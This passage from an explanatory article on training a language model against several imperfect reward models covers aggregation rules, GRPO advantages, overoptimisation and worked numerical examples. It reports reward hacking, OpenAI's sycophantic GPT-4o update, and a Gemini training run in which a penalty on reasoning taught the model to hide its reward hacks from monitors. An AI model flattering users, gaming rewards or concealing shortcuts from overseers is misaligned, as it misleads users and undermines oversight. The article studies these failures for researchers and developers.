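# Conflict and error when a policy is trained on several imperfect reward models

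## Training a policy on several reward models

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on judgements of its responses, whereas earlier stages of training give it text to imitate. People compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices. Training then adjusts the language model, here called the policy, so that its responses score higher. The reward model's predicted scores replace human judgements at this stage because collecting a judgement for every response would be too slow and expensive.

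Many training runs now score each response in several ways. One reward model may score helpfulness and another safety, while a program checks whether the code in the response runs. Each score is sometimes wrong, and the scores often disagree, but the usual training algorithms need a single number for each response. How much harm a wrong score can do depends on the formula used to combine the scores into that number.

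### From comparisons to a score

Most reward models rest on the Bradley–Terry model, an old statistical model of paired comparisons. It gives every response y to a prompt x a score r(x, y), and turns the gap between two scores into a probability:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Equal scores mean even odds. A gap of 1 means a 73% chance that a person prefers the higher-scoring response, and a gap of 3 means 95%. To train a reward model, as Lambert (2026) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, developers take a language model, attach a small layer that outputs one number, and adjust the whole to minimise

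−log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected))

over a dataset of human choices. The loss is close to zero when the chosen response scores far above the rejected one, and it grows as the order reverses.

The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding 5 to every score changes no predictions. A score of 4 from one reward model therefore can't be compared with a 4 from another until the two models' scores are put on a common scale.

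A developer can also build a judge without this training, either by prompting a language model to compare two responses and give a verdict (a "generative reward model", or "LLM-as-a-judge"), or by writing a program that runs tests or checks the answer against a known solution. The term "verifier" covers all of these.

### Improving the policy against the score

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-n selection, which samples n responses, scores them all, and keeps the one with the highest score. This leaves the policy unchanged, but the selected responses follow a different distribution from the sampled ones. The usual measure of that shift is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they separate. For best-of-n, it equals log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 5.9 for the best of 1,000 responses and only about 10 for the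 best of 60,000.

Reinforcement learning changes the policy's weights instead. The policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and each update makes high-scoring responses more likely. Left alone, this can carry the policy a long way from sensible text, so most implementations subtract a KL penalty and maximise

average reward − β × KL(policy ‖ starting model)

The penalty bites hardest where the policy puts a lot of probability on text to which the starting model gives very little. With a fixed reward model this objective has an exact solution, which Lambert derives: the best policy gives each response a probability proportional to

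(starting model's probability) × exp(r(x, y) / β)

With β = 0.5, one extra point of reward multiplies a response's odds by e², or about 7.4, even if the point comes from an error in the reward model.

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced, is now among the most common algorithms for this step. For each prompt the policy produces a group of G responses, and the algorithm compares each reward with the rest of its group:

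A_i = (r_i − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

A_i is the advantage of response i, and every token (word fragment) in the response receives the same value. A positive value makes the response more likely, and a negative value makes it less likely. If one of four responses passes a test, the rewards are 1, 0, 0, 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.43. The passing response then gets an advantage of +1.73, and the others get −0.58 each. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) points out that the update vanishes if all four rewards are equal.

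Dividing by the standard deviation gives rewards of 0.51, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.50 exactly the same advantages as rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0. A difference of 0.01, which in a learned score may be pure noise, therefore produces as large an update as a difference of 1. Some variants of GRPO drop the division.

### Overoptimisation

A policy trained against an imperfect score improves at first, but then often gets worse while the score keeps rising, which is called overoptimisation. It differs from overfitting, where a model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task. An overoptimised policy scores higher on new prompts too, but the higher scores no longer reflect progress towards the intended goal. Lambert gives the examples of long, confident answers that help nobody and strings of rare tokens that happen to trigger high scores.

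Measuring the effect takes a huge number of quality judgements, which is why Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the humans. They took a reward model with 6 billion parameters and declared it the truth. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and smaller "proxy" reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, learned from those labels. The researchers then optimised against a proxy and watched the gold score. It rose and then fell. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, they fitted

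best-of-n: gold score = d × (α − β d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (α − β log d)

where α and β are fitted constants (this β has nothing to do with the penalty weight above). For best-of-n the peak comes at d = α/(2β), and at twice that distance the gold score is back where it started. The team settled on the best-of-n formula with data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000. Larger proxies and more training data both softened the decline.

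Independent, normally distributed noise in the proxy score would not explain why the gold score falls rather than just levelling off. Gao and colleagues work out that if the proxy score is true quality plus such noise, and quality is also normally distributed, each extra point of proxy score brings Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(noise)) points of real quality. If noise varies as much as quality does, half of every gain is real, so more optimisation would never hurt. The observed decline must therefore involve another kind of error, such as errors that grow as the policy moves towards responses unlike those the proxy learned from.

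In the same experiments, the widely used KL penalty did not raise the gold score at any given distance from the starting model. It made the gold score settle earlier, much as stopping the run early would have done. This result may depend on the training settings used.

A weakness of this design is that the gold model is itself a learned model with the same architecture as the proxies, and people may differ from a proxy in ways that another reward model doesn't. It is still the standard test. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, applied it to language-model judges of creative writing. Their gold judge had 32 billion parameters and learned from Reddit votes on stories; the proxy judges had between 0.6 and 14 billion. Each policy received an Elo rating, which converts wins and losses into a number as in chess. Across eight matched set-ups, policies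 lost an average of 60 Elo points between their peak and the end of training when the proxy judge gave only a verdict, and 130 when it reasoned first. Noise alone would usually produce some loss on this measure, because the best of nearly fifty noisy snapshots will usually beat the last one. But noise is unlikely to explain why one policy under a reasoning judge fell from 803 to 501.

Accuracy on a fixed test set is at best a rough guide to how a judge performs once a policy is optimising against it, and this matters more when there are several judges to choose between. In the same experiments, the reasoning judges agreed with the gold labels on a fixed set of stories more often than the verdict-only judges did, at every size tested. Yet the verdict-only judges trained the policy with the higher peak in seven of the eight set-ups. That ranking is uncertain because the two kinds of judge learned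 by different methods, and when Raychev and colleagues had another model compare 80 pairs of the resulting stories, it picked the verdict-only side only 42 times. Comparing two versions of the same reasoning judge avoids the difference in training method. The version that matched 79.2% of the gold labels trained a better policy, by the gold judge's ratings, than a later version that matched 82.3%.

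### Why developers use several reward models

One reason to use several reward models is to reduce overoptimisation. Several proxies for the same target may have different errors, so a combined score should be harder to exploit than a single proxy. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (Xiao and Zhu, 2026) suggests building such a collection, called an ensemble, by training reward models on different subsets of the data or on different sources, or by using several existing language models as judges. An ensemble takes more memory and computing time than a single model, and *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2026) describes versions that need less of both because the members share most of their weights and differ only in a small added part.

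Developers also want more than one thing from a model. Safe RLHF, for example, learns a reward for helpfulness and a separate cost for unsafe content. Rubrics can divide the reward further. A rubric is a list of criteria for a good response to a particular prompt, so a single prompt may involve a dozen separate scores. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) gives the reward as Σ w_k × s_k, where s_k is the score on criterion k and w_k is its weight.

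The remaining reason to combine rewards is that learned scores and programmatic checks cover gaps in each other. DeepSeek trained its model R1-Zero purely on rules that checked the answer and its format. The model learned to reason, but it mixed languages in its answers. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) recounts that, for the full R1 model, the company added later stages that drew on human preferences. In *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), a language model grades each output on five dimensions, for a total between 5 and 25, and on part of the data a program adds a pass-or-fail verdict worth 0 or 25. The developers combine the two scores at 9:1 and call the program an objective anchor against reward hacking, but its influence is small. If the ratio is a pair of weights, passing the check adds 2.5 points, and an output can make up for failing it with about 2.8 extra points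 from the judge.

### Two kinds of disagreement

Suppose two reward models both estimate factual accuracy, and they rank the same two responses in opposite orders. At least one of them is wrong. On a common scale, write each score as the true value t plus an error, so that r₁ = t + e₁ and r₂ = t + e₂. Then

r₁ − r₂ = e₁ − e₂

The true value drops out and only error is left. (The reverse doesn't hold. Two models that make the same mistake agree perfectly.)

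Now suppose that one model estimates helpfulness and the other safety. Someone asks how to make a cleaning product stronger, and the response explains exactly which chemicals to mix. The helpfulness score is high, the safety score is low, and both may be right. With separate true values t₁ and t₂,

r₁ − r₂ = (t₁ − t₂) + (e₁ − e₂)

and the gap may be entirely real, entirely error, or some of each.

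The remedy for an error is to find the bad estimate and give it less influence. In a real conflict there is no bad estimate to find, and somebody has to decide how much helpfulness a given amount of safety is worth. This difference is easy to miss because the arithmetic is often identical. Xiao and Zhu's formula for combining an ensemble is the same weighted sum that rubrics use, but the weights in an ensemble with one target represent how much to trust each reward model, while those in a rubric represent how much each criterion matters.

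### Rules for combining the scores

An aggregation rule combines the separate scores into the single reward used in training. The table applies the common rules to a response that reward models A, B and C score at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1.

| Rule | Reward used for training | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | average of all scores | 0.60 |
| Median | middle score | 0.80 |
| Minimum | lowest score | 0.10 |
| Mean less a disagreement penalty | average minus λ times the variance of the scores (here λ = 1) | 0.47 |
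| Weighted sum | Σ w_k × r_k (here with weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2) | 0.71 |
| Switching | the score of whichever judge suits the response | 0.10 if that judge is C |

*AgentOmnia* (2026), a project that trains models to act as agents, uses switching. A router sends each response to rule-based checks, rubric scoring or both. If a rule-based check fails to run, a language model judges the response instead.

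The rules differ in how they handle reward models that lack a common scale. Adding 5 to every score from reward model C raises the mean or weighted sum by the same amount for every response in a GRPO group. The group average rises equally, so the advantages don't change. Under the minimum, C's score may never be the lowest again, in which case C no longer affects training. Gao and colleagues removed such offsets by shifting each reward model's scores so that the starting policy's responses averaged zero. Multiplying C's scores by ten causes a separate problem, because C will then dominate a plain average.

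Even with well-matched scales, summing rewards into a single number loses information. If one response passes a safety check and fails an accuracy check, and another does the reverse, both total 1. GRPO on the summed reward then gives them the same advantage. *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* (2026) describes this collapse as a general problem of training on several rewards. The total also doesn't show whether the accuracy check wrongly failed the first response.

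## How one wrong reward model changes what the policy learns

Suppose a policy writes three responses to one prompt, and three reward models estimate the overall quality of each response, with scores mostly between 0 and 1. Response A is the best, B is decent and C is bad. The third reward model makes one mistake, giving C a score of 3.0 when an accurate score would be 0.1.

| Response | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Mean | Median | Minimum |
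|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (best) | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| B (decent) | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| C (bad) | 0.1 | 0.2 | 3.0 | 1.10 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

C has the highest mean score, even though two of the three reward models score it far below the others. A has the highest median and the highest minimum.

The wrong score for C also changes how training treats A and B. If these three responses form a GRPO group and the developers average the reward models' scores, the advantages are −0.54 for A, −0.86 for B and +1.40 for C. With an accurate score for C, they would have been +0.83, +0.57 and −1.41. One wrong score out of nine reverses the direction of all three updates, so training makes the good responses rarer and the bad one more common.

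The third reward model could instead err in the other direction, giving C an accurate 0.1 but A a score of −1.0.

| Response | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Mean | Median | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (best) | 0.8 | 0.7 | −1.0 | 0.17 | 0.70 | −1.00 |
| B (decent) | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| C (bad) | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

B scores highest under the mean and the minimum, and A scores highest only under the median. Using the minimum also makes training raise the probability of C, the bad response, because A's mistaken score of −1.0 pulls the group's average down to −0.13, below C's score. The resulting advantages are −1.37 for A, +1.00 for B and +0.37 for C.

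The policy can exploit a reward model that scores too high, and a reward model that scores too low can block good behaviour. Taking the minimum score protects against scores that are too high, since a single inflated score can't lift a response above the lowest of its other scores, but it doesn't protect against scores that are too low. Taking the mean partly protects against both, because it divides each error by the number of reward models. With three reward models, the third model's error on C has to exceed 1.7 (three times the gap between the accurate means of A and C) before C overtakes A. With ten and the same gap, the error would have to exceed 5.7.

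The median works well here only because the reward model that disagrees with the others is wrong. The nine numbers don't show that the third reward model is the faulty one. The second table would look exactly the same if A contained a dangerous mistake that only the third reward model could detect, and the median would then discard the only correct score for A. The median also fails when most of the reward models make the same mistake.

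### Why training magnifies the error

The example covers one group of responses. Over a whole training run the effect compounds, and the exponential formula for the best policy under a KL penalty gives its size. Write R(y) for the weighted sum of the scores, with weight w_k on reward model k, π₀ for the starting policy and π* for the best one. For responses C and A, the formula gives

π*(C) / π*(A) = [π₀(C) / π₀(A)] × exp((R(C) − R(A)) / β)

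Suppose that reward model k scores C too high by an amount e. R(C) rises by w_k × e and nothing else changes. Because the exponential of a sum is a product, the error multiplies C's odds against every other response by

exp(w_k × e / β)

In the first table the error is 2.9 and the weight is 1/3, so C's combined reward is 0.97 too high. The next table shows how this affects a policy that starts out producing the three responses equally often.

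| β | Factor by which the error multiplies C's odds | C's final share, accurate score | C's final share, wrong score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.6 | 23% | 44% |
| 0.3 | 25 | 8% | 68% |
| 0.1 | 16,000 | 0.2% | 97% |

Halving β squares the factor. A developer can avoid this by keeping β high, but a high β also limits how much the policy learns from accurate scores. With no errors, A's share is only 40% at β = 1, compared with 66% at β = 0.1.

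The same formula applies when a reward model scores a response too low. In the second table, the third reward model scores A too low by 1.6, which at β = 0.1 divides A's odds by about 200. This error may be harder to notice in practice. When a policy exploits an inflated score, bad responses fill the samples that developers read, but a good response that the policy has stopped producing is absent from those samples.

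Even a reward model with no bias at the start acquires one. Suppose that its errors average zero over the starting policy's responses, follow a normal distribution with standard deviation s, and have nothing to do with true quality or with the other reward models' scores. Training weights responses by exp(w × e / β), which favours those with positive errors, and the average error moves from zero to

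w × s² / β

With s = 0.5, w = 1/3 and β = 0.1, that is 0.83, and doubling the noise would quadruple it. The reward model was right on average before training, but it now overrates the policy's typical response by more than one and a half standard deviations. Errors of this kind inflate the measured reward but don't make the policy worse because, as Gao and colleagues explained, part of every gain is still real.

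The formula describes the policy that training would reach if it ran to completion, but most runs stop well short of that. The result also depends on the starting policy. If it produced C once in a million responses and split the rest evenly between A and B, the wrong score would raise C only to about one response in 14,000, even at β = 0.1. However, many developers now train with no KL penalty. As β falls to zero, the formula puts all the probability on the highest-scoring response, and only the length of the run and the responses the policy happens to sample limit how far it moves toward that response.

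### Reward models with wider ranges

The magnification depends on w × e, so a reward model with a small weight can still do great harm if its scores, and hence its errors, are large. The same is true of its influence in general. Suppose that two reward models' scores have a standard deviation of 0.2 across responses, a third's have a standard deviation of 2, and the three are uncorrelated. In a plain sum, the third accounts for

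2² / (2² + 0.2² + 0.2²) = 98%

of the variation in the total. If the first two each prefer A to C by 0.3, which is a large gap on their scales, and the third prefers C by 0.7, which is a small gap on its own scale, C wins. The three nominally equal weights amount to a decision to use one reward model.

Reward models can end up with wide or narrow score ranges because of how they learn. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a gap of about 0.4 between the scores of two responses predicts a 60% preference, so a well-fitted reward model for a quality on which people often disagree will have small gaps. For a second reward model, trained on a quality on which 95% of people agree, the right gap is about 2.9. A plain sum therefore gives the second model about seven times as much influence, only because its target was easier to predict. Politeness, for example, may be easier to predict than sound medical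 advice.

GRPO divides by the standard deviation only after adding the rewards, so the division doesn't correct for differences in range between the reward models. Developers can instead standardise each reward model's scores within the group before adding them. This balances the ranges, but it also magnifies trivial differences, as GRPO's own division does.

Clipping the scores to the expected range is a cruder fix and only partly works, because a wrong score within that range can still change the result. If the developers clip every score to between 0 and 1, C's 3.0 becomes 1.0, its mean falls to 0.43, and A wins again. When the error is instead A's −1.0, clipping raises that score to 0 and A's mean to only 0.50, so A still loses to B.

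### When an added reward made a model worse

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models on several reward signals, and that this update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of responses. The new signal was often right, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users' ratings can also favour agreeable responses.

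OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes in the update together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Nobody has to lower a weight for this to happen. Suppose the primary reward gives an honest response 0.7 and a flattering one 0.6, so the honest response wins. User ratings give them 0.6 and 0.9. Add the ratings at half weight and the totals are 1.00 and 1.05. The primary reward model still prefers honesty by the same amount, but its preference no longer decides the outcome. (These numbers are invented; the company did not publish its own.)

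The ratings may not be the only cause of the sycophancy. The same update also changed how the model used its memory of past conversations and added fresher data, and OpenAI had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone.

Before release, the usual automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. OpenAI uses thumbs ratings as one of the measures in these user trials, so the trial partly measured the same signal that training had just increased. A few expert testers reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released the model anyway and began to withdraw it three days later.

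Google made the opposite mistake and penalized something useful. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to catch cheating. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a small run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to this reasoning. No production model came out of the run. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the figures, in a passage reproduced by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. By the end of the run, words associated with reward hacking had become 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features associated with hacking had become 26% more common in the solutions. The share of hacks that went unmentioned in the reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

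The policy could have avoided the penalty by taking fewer shortcuts or by mentioning them less, and it learned to do the latter. In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the scoring, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the misplaced penalty caused the drop. Like response A in the second table, a candid admission was desirable but received a very low score.

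In *Peak-Then-Collapse and the Four Interface Channels of Knowledge-Graph Tool Use* (2026), as summarised by Zhang and colleagues, Sun and Kazakov trained a model to answer questions by querying a knowledge graph, a database of things and the links between them. One reward went to answers that mentioned an item the model had retrieved. This reward seems sensible, since a good answer should draw on what the search found, but the policy could collect it by making one query, copying an item from the result and stopping.

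The other case is *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), by Yao and colleagues. According to Zhang and colleagues, adding a reward for citing visual evidence made hacking worse when a program checked for keywords, but a corresponding change helped in a setting where a model that can interpret images did the checking. The aim was reasonable in both settings, but a response could more easily pass the keyword check without meeting that aim.

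Inflated scores can cause the same problem within a single response. Some systems reward each step of a model's reasoning and add up the scores, so a policy can get a high total from a few steps with very high scores. PURE, a method Zhang and colleagues also describe, bases the learning signal on the lowest-scoring step instead, so, as in the first table, one inflated score can't make up for low ones.

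### Why many errors do little harm

These cases all went wrong, but developers routinely train on faulty rewards, and most of the resulting models improve. That would be hard to explain if policies were as fragile as the three-response example suggests.

Part of the explanation is that errors unrelated to the content of a response tend to cancel. Take a verifier that only passes or fails responses. It wrongly passes a fraction a of the bad ones and wrongly fails a fraction b of the good ones, at random. Good responses then earn 1 − b on average and bad ones earn a, so the gap between them is

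1 − a − b

With a = 10% and b = 20%, the gap shrinks from 1 to 0.7. Learning is slower and noisier but still goes in the right direction as long as a + b is less than 1. The argument fails if the errors cluster. Suppose the verifier is wrong about only 1% of responses, but those are the ones containing a particular phrase, and it always passes them. A policy that learns to use the phrase gets full reward every time.

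Clustered errors can be harmless too. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, worked out mathematically which responses gain probability during training. They used a simplified policy with a single prompt and assumed exact updates instead of estimates from samples. Each response has a logit, the number that determines its probability. In the simplest version of their model, the logit of response y changes at the rate

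π(y) × (r(y) − V)

where π(y) is the response's current probability, r(y) is its reward and V is the policy's current average reward.

The sign depends on r(y) − V, so overrating a bad response generally does no harm if its score stays below the average. In the first table, the third reward model could have given C any score up to 1.7, an error of 1.6, and C's mean would still have been below the group's average, so training would correctly have made C less likely.

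The rate also depends on π(y), which means that an error about a response the policy almost never writes has little effect. Shang and colleagues prove a precise version. Suppose the faulty reward and the true one differ only on some set of responses. Then training on either gives nearly the same policy, to within a distance ε, provided that the starting policy's probability of writing anything in the set is at most

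2ε / (Δ × exp(10 B² T))

Here Δ is the largest error, T is the training time and B measures the size of the features that the simplified policy uses. The guarantee weakens very fast as T grows because T is in the exponent. With B = 1, each extra unit of time makes the permitted probability 22,000 times smaller. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so longer runs that the proof doesn't cover may also be safe. This result is consistent with the exponential formula for the best policy, because that formula describes the end of a run long enough to find the rare response.

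Some reward model errors even help the policy learn. Imagine that a policy gives an excellent response 1% of the time, a mediocre one 50% of the time and a worthless one otherwise, with true rewards of 1, 0.6 and 0. The average reward is 0.31. The mediocre response's logit rises at a rate of 0.5 × (0.6 − 0.31) = 0.145, and the excellent one's at 0.01 × (1 − 0.31) = 0.007, about twenty times slower. The policy shifts towards the mediocre response, and Shang and colleagues prove that it can stay near such a response for an arbitrarily long time. If the reward model wrongly gave the mediocre response a reward of 0, only the excellent response's logit would rise.

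Errors too small to cause reward hacking can still do harm. Giving a poor response a middling score can slow progress, even if the best response still scores highest. The same paper shows that partial credit for partly correct answers can backfire if the starting policy is much more likely to produce those than fully correct ones.

Shang and colleagues also used the theory to build accuracy measures for reward models, which give more weight to the mistakes that should matter most. Across models from the Llama, OLMo and Qwen families, these measures usually predicted the trained policy's performance better than plain accuracy did. This suggests the theory is at least partly right about which errors matter, but the correlation was sometimes still weak, so developers can't yet depend on these measures to test reward models.

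In more extreme experiments, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Mirage or Method?*, trained two models with correct rewards, random rewards that carried no information, rewards for incorrect answers, and rewards for formatting alone. They tested mathematics on MATH500 and reasoning on several benchmarks, including BBH and the "Operation" part of KOR-Bench.

| Model and test | Before training | Correct reward | Random reward | Incorrect reward | Format reward |
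|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH500 | 40.8 | 71.0 | 57.5 | 57.0 | 55.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Operation | 27.2 | 82.4 | 53.6 | 60.8 | 37.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, BBH | 45.2 | 62.7 | 32.7 | 30.3 | 44.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Operation | 60.4 | 76.0 | 69.2 | 70.0 | 68.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH500 | 32.5 | 38.6 | 26.8 | 26.4 | 31.5 |

A random reward raised Qwen's score on MATH500 by nearly 17 points but lowered Llama's by almost 6. Wu and colleagues' explanation is that almost any reward brings out an ability the model already has, meaning that its attempts at the task often include a correct one before training. They also considered whether Qwen had been trained on the test questions. It probably had been trained on some, since it could complete 40% of MATH500 problems word for word from the first 80% of the text. But neither model could do this for any of the Operation problems, and bad rewards helped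 there too.

The rule has exceptions. Wu and colleagues class the "Counterfactual" part of KOR-Bench as a task at which both models were already strong, yet rewarding incorrect answers lowered both models' scores on it. Even when a bad reward does little damage, the policy can miss gains that a correct reward would have produced. The correct reward did best in every row of the table, and on MATH500 Qwen scored 13.5 points lower with random rewards than with correct ones. Any gain from a random reward also can't come from anything the reward measured. These experiments cover errors that were random, reversed or blind to content, none of which gives a policy a specific flaw to exploit over a long run.

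The best evidence on ordinary errors comes from *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues, 2026). The team trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on medical questions, and the largest also on legal and financial questions. A language model, the verifier, checked each response against a rubric, and the reward was the weighted sum of its pass-or-fail verdicts. The team screened 52 verifiers and chose 12 for training. Each run used one verifier and no effective KL penalty. Three expensive models (Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5) then graded the trained policies.

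Cheap verifiers did well. Gemma 4 26B cost 45 cents per 1,000 tasks in one comparison, against $133 for Claude Opus 4.6. Policies trained with Gemma scored on average 1 point out of 100 below those trained with the best verifier for each test, and got 95% of the available improvement. Choosing the cheapest verifier with at least 80% accuracy lost 2.7 points on average, but it lost 6.2 points on the mixed set of medical questions and kept less than half of the improvement there. The researchers chose both Gemma and the 80% rule after seeing the results, so a developer choosing in advance might do worse.

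The rubric probably accounts for some of this tolerance. Each task had about a dozen criteria, each scored 0 or 1. If the criteria had equal weight, one wrong verdict would move the reward by about 0.08, too little to have the effect of the 3.0 in the first table. The errors are also ones that competent language models make naturally. Plesner and colleagues did not analyse which kinds of mistake led to which results, and they didn't combine several verifiers in one reward. The three graders may also make some of the same mistakes as the verifiers, although two human experts who reviewed 50 of Claude's verdicts found no errors.

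Even here, policies could tolerate only so much verifier error. LFM2 24B was a weak verifier, with an F1 score of 0.54 on the hard medical questions. (F1 combines the share of the verifier's passes that were correct with the share of correct answers it passed, and a perfect score is 1.) The 8-billion-parameter policy still improved under it, but the 1.7-billion-parameter policy ended well below where it started. A higher F1 score did not guarantee improvement either. Gemma 4 26B and Qwen3 8B both scored about 0.76, but Gemma produced some of the best policies while Qwen3 left the policy worse than before training.

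F1 counts each wrong verdict separately, but GRPO updates the policy using differences in combined reward within a group. A verifier can make many mistakes without changing those differences, or reverse them with only a few. Zhang and colleagues report that the developers of AgentOmnia therefore test candidate reward models by how often they give an advantage the wrong sign. The 3.0 in the first table is one wrong verdict, but it gives three advantages the wrong sign.

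## Averaging the scores and penalising disagreement

When several reward models estimate the same quality, the simplest way to reduce their errors is to average their scores. Suppose that K reward models make errors that average zero, have variance σ² and are independent of one another. The error in the average score then has variance

σ² / K

Averaging five reward models cuts the variance of the error to a fifth and the typical size of an error to 45% of its original value. If the errors are normally distributed, averaging K reward models also reduces how much the fully trained policy's typical response is overrated, from σ²/β to σ²/(Kβ).

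Averaging the scores doesn't require knowing which reward model is right. But Coste, Anwar and colleagues argue in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) that a policy can still raise the average by exploiting one faulty reward model, even if all the others are accurate.

The average also discards information about how much the reward models disagree. Scores of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.6 have the same mean as scores of 0, 0 and 1.8, but in the second case at least one reward model is badly wrong. Critics of plain averaging want to treat a wide spread as a warning and lower the reward.

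### Two cautious rules

Worst-case optimisation is another name for the minimum rule:

reward = min(r₁, …, r_K)

Uncertainty-weighted optimisation, the mean less a disagreement penalty, is milder:

reward = mean(r₁, …, r_K) − λ × variance(r₁, …, r_K)

In the three-response example, the bad response C had scores of 0.1, 0.2 and 3.0, which gave it the highest mean. The variance of those scores is 1.81, against 0.007 for the best response, A. A overtakes C when

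0.70 − 0.007λ > 1.10 − 1.81λ

which requires λ to be above about 0.22. With a smaller λ the bad response still wins. The threshold depends on the scale of the scores. Doubling every score doubles the means but quadruples the variances, so the threshold falls to 0.11.

The variance penalty puts a ceiling on what a policy can gain from one faulty reward model. If K − 1 reward models score a response correctly and the remaining one overrates it by e, the combined reward is too high by

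e/K − λ × e² × (K − 1)/K²

The policy can still gain from small errors, but the squared term eventually dominates and limits the gain to 1/(4λ(K − 1)). With three reward models and λ = 0.5, the limit is 0.25, whereas under a plain average the gain has no limit.

When the faulty score is too low, e is negative and both terms lower the reward. In the earlier example where one reward model wrongly gave A a score of −1.0, A's mean was 0.17, still above C's 0.13. Any λ above 0.05 puts A below C. So any λ large enough to demote the bad response in the first case also ranks the best response last in the second.

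Coste and colleagues chose λ by experiment. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive a value for it. They imagine an opponent who can shift weight towards the lower scores, but who pays β times the KL divergence between the new weights and the original ones. The worst this opponent can do to a response is to reduce its reward to

−β × log(mean of exp(−r_k / β))

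As β grows, the opponent is penalised more for any change, so the result approaches the mean; as β approaches zero, the result approaches the minimum. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the formula equals the mean minus variance/(2β), which is uncertainty-weighted optimisation with λ = 1/(2β). Hahami and colleagues use the same β here as in the KL penalty on the policy, but only for simplicity; the two could differ.

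The next table applies these rules to the three responses. Each "exact formula" row uses the β that corresponds to the λ in the row above it.

| Rule | A (best) | B (decent) | C (bad) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.70 | 0.63 | 1.10 |
| Variance penalty, λ = 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.92 |
| Variance penalty, λ = 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.20 |
| Exact formula, β = 1 | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.53 |
| Variance penalty, λ = 5 | 0.67 | 0.56 | −7.93 |
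| Exact formula, β = 0.1 | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.18 |
| Minimum | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.10 |

With λ = 5, C's reward is −7.93, although no reward model scored it below 0.10. Hahami and colleagues point out that no weighting of the actual scores could justify such a number. In GRPO, one extreme reward also inflates the standard deviation of the whole group. A and B get advantages of +0.72 and +0.69 as a result, so training barely distinguishes the best response from the decent one. With λ = 0.5, their advantages are +0.86 and +0.54.

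A small ensemble also gives a poor estimate of the variance in scores. If the scores are normally distributed, the typical relative error of the estimate from K reward models is √(2/(K − 1)), or 71% for five models. Much of the penalty on any one response may therefore be noise. Hahami and colleagues add that the penalty only helps if the variance tracks how wrong the scores are likely to be, and ordinary reward-model training does not guarantee this. Their paper is a derivation and reports no training runs.

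### Scores need a common zero

Taking the minimum of several scores assumes that a 2 from one reward model is higher than a 1 from another. Bradley–Terry training doesn't guarantee this, because it compares only responses to the same prompt and so leaves each reward model's zero point free. Each model's scores can shift by a different constant, C(x), for each prompt x.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) proves that two reward functions predict the same preferences and have the same best policy if they differ only by a constant added to every score for the same prompt. Such a constant is therefore harmless with one reward model, but it matters a great deal with several.

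| | Y | Z | Higher-scoring response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 2.0 | 1.0 | Y |
| Model 2 | 0.0 | 0.5 | Z |
| Minimum | 0.0 | 0.5 | Z |
| Model 2 plus 5 | 5.0 | 5.5 | Z |
| New minimum | 2.0 | 1.0 | Y |

Adding 5 to model 2's scores changes none of its preferences, but it changes which response has the higher minimum score, because the minimum comes from whichever reward model has the lower constant on that prompt. Y has the higher mean both before and after the shift. The two scores are further apart for Y before the shift and for Z after it, so a variance penalty would also switch from favouring Z to favouring Y.

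Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, call the median and minimum "meaningless" under these conditions. Their remedy is to add a small term to the training loss:

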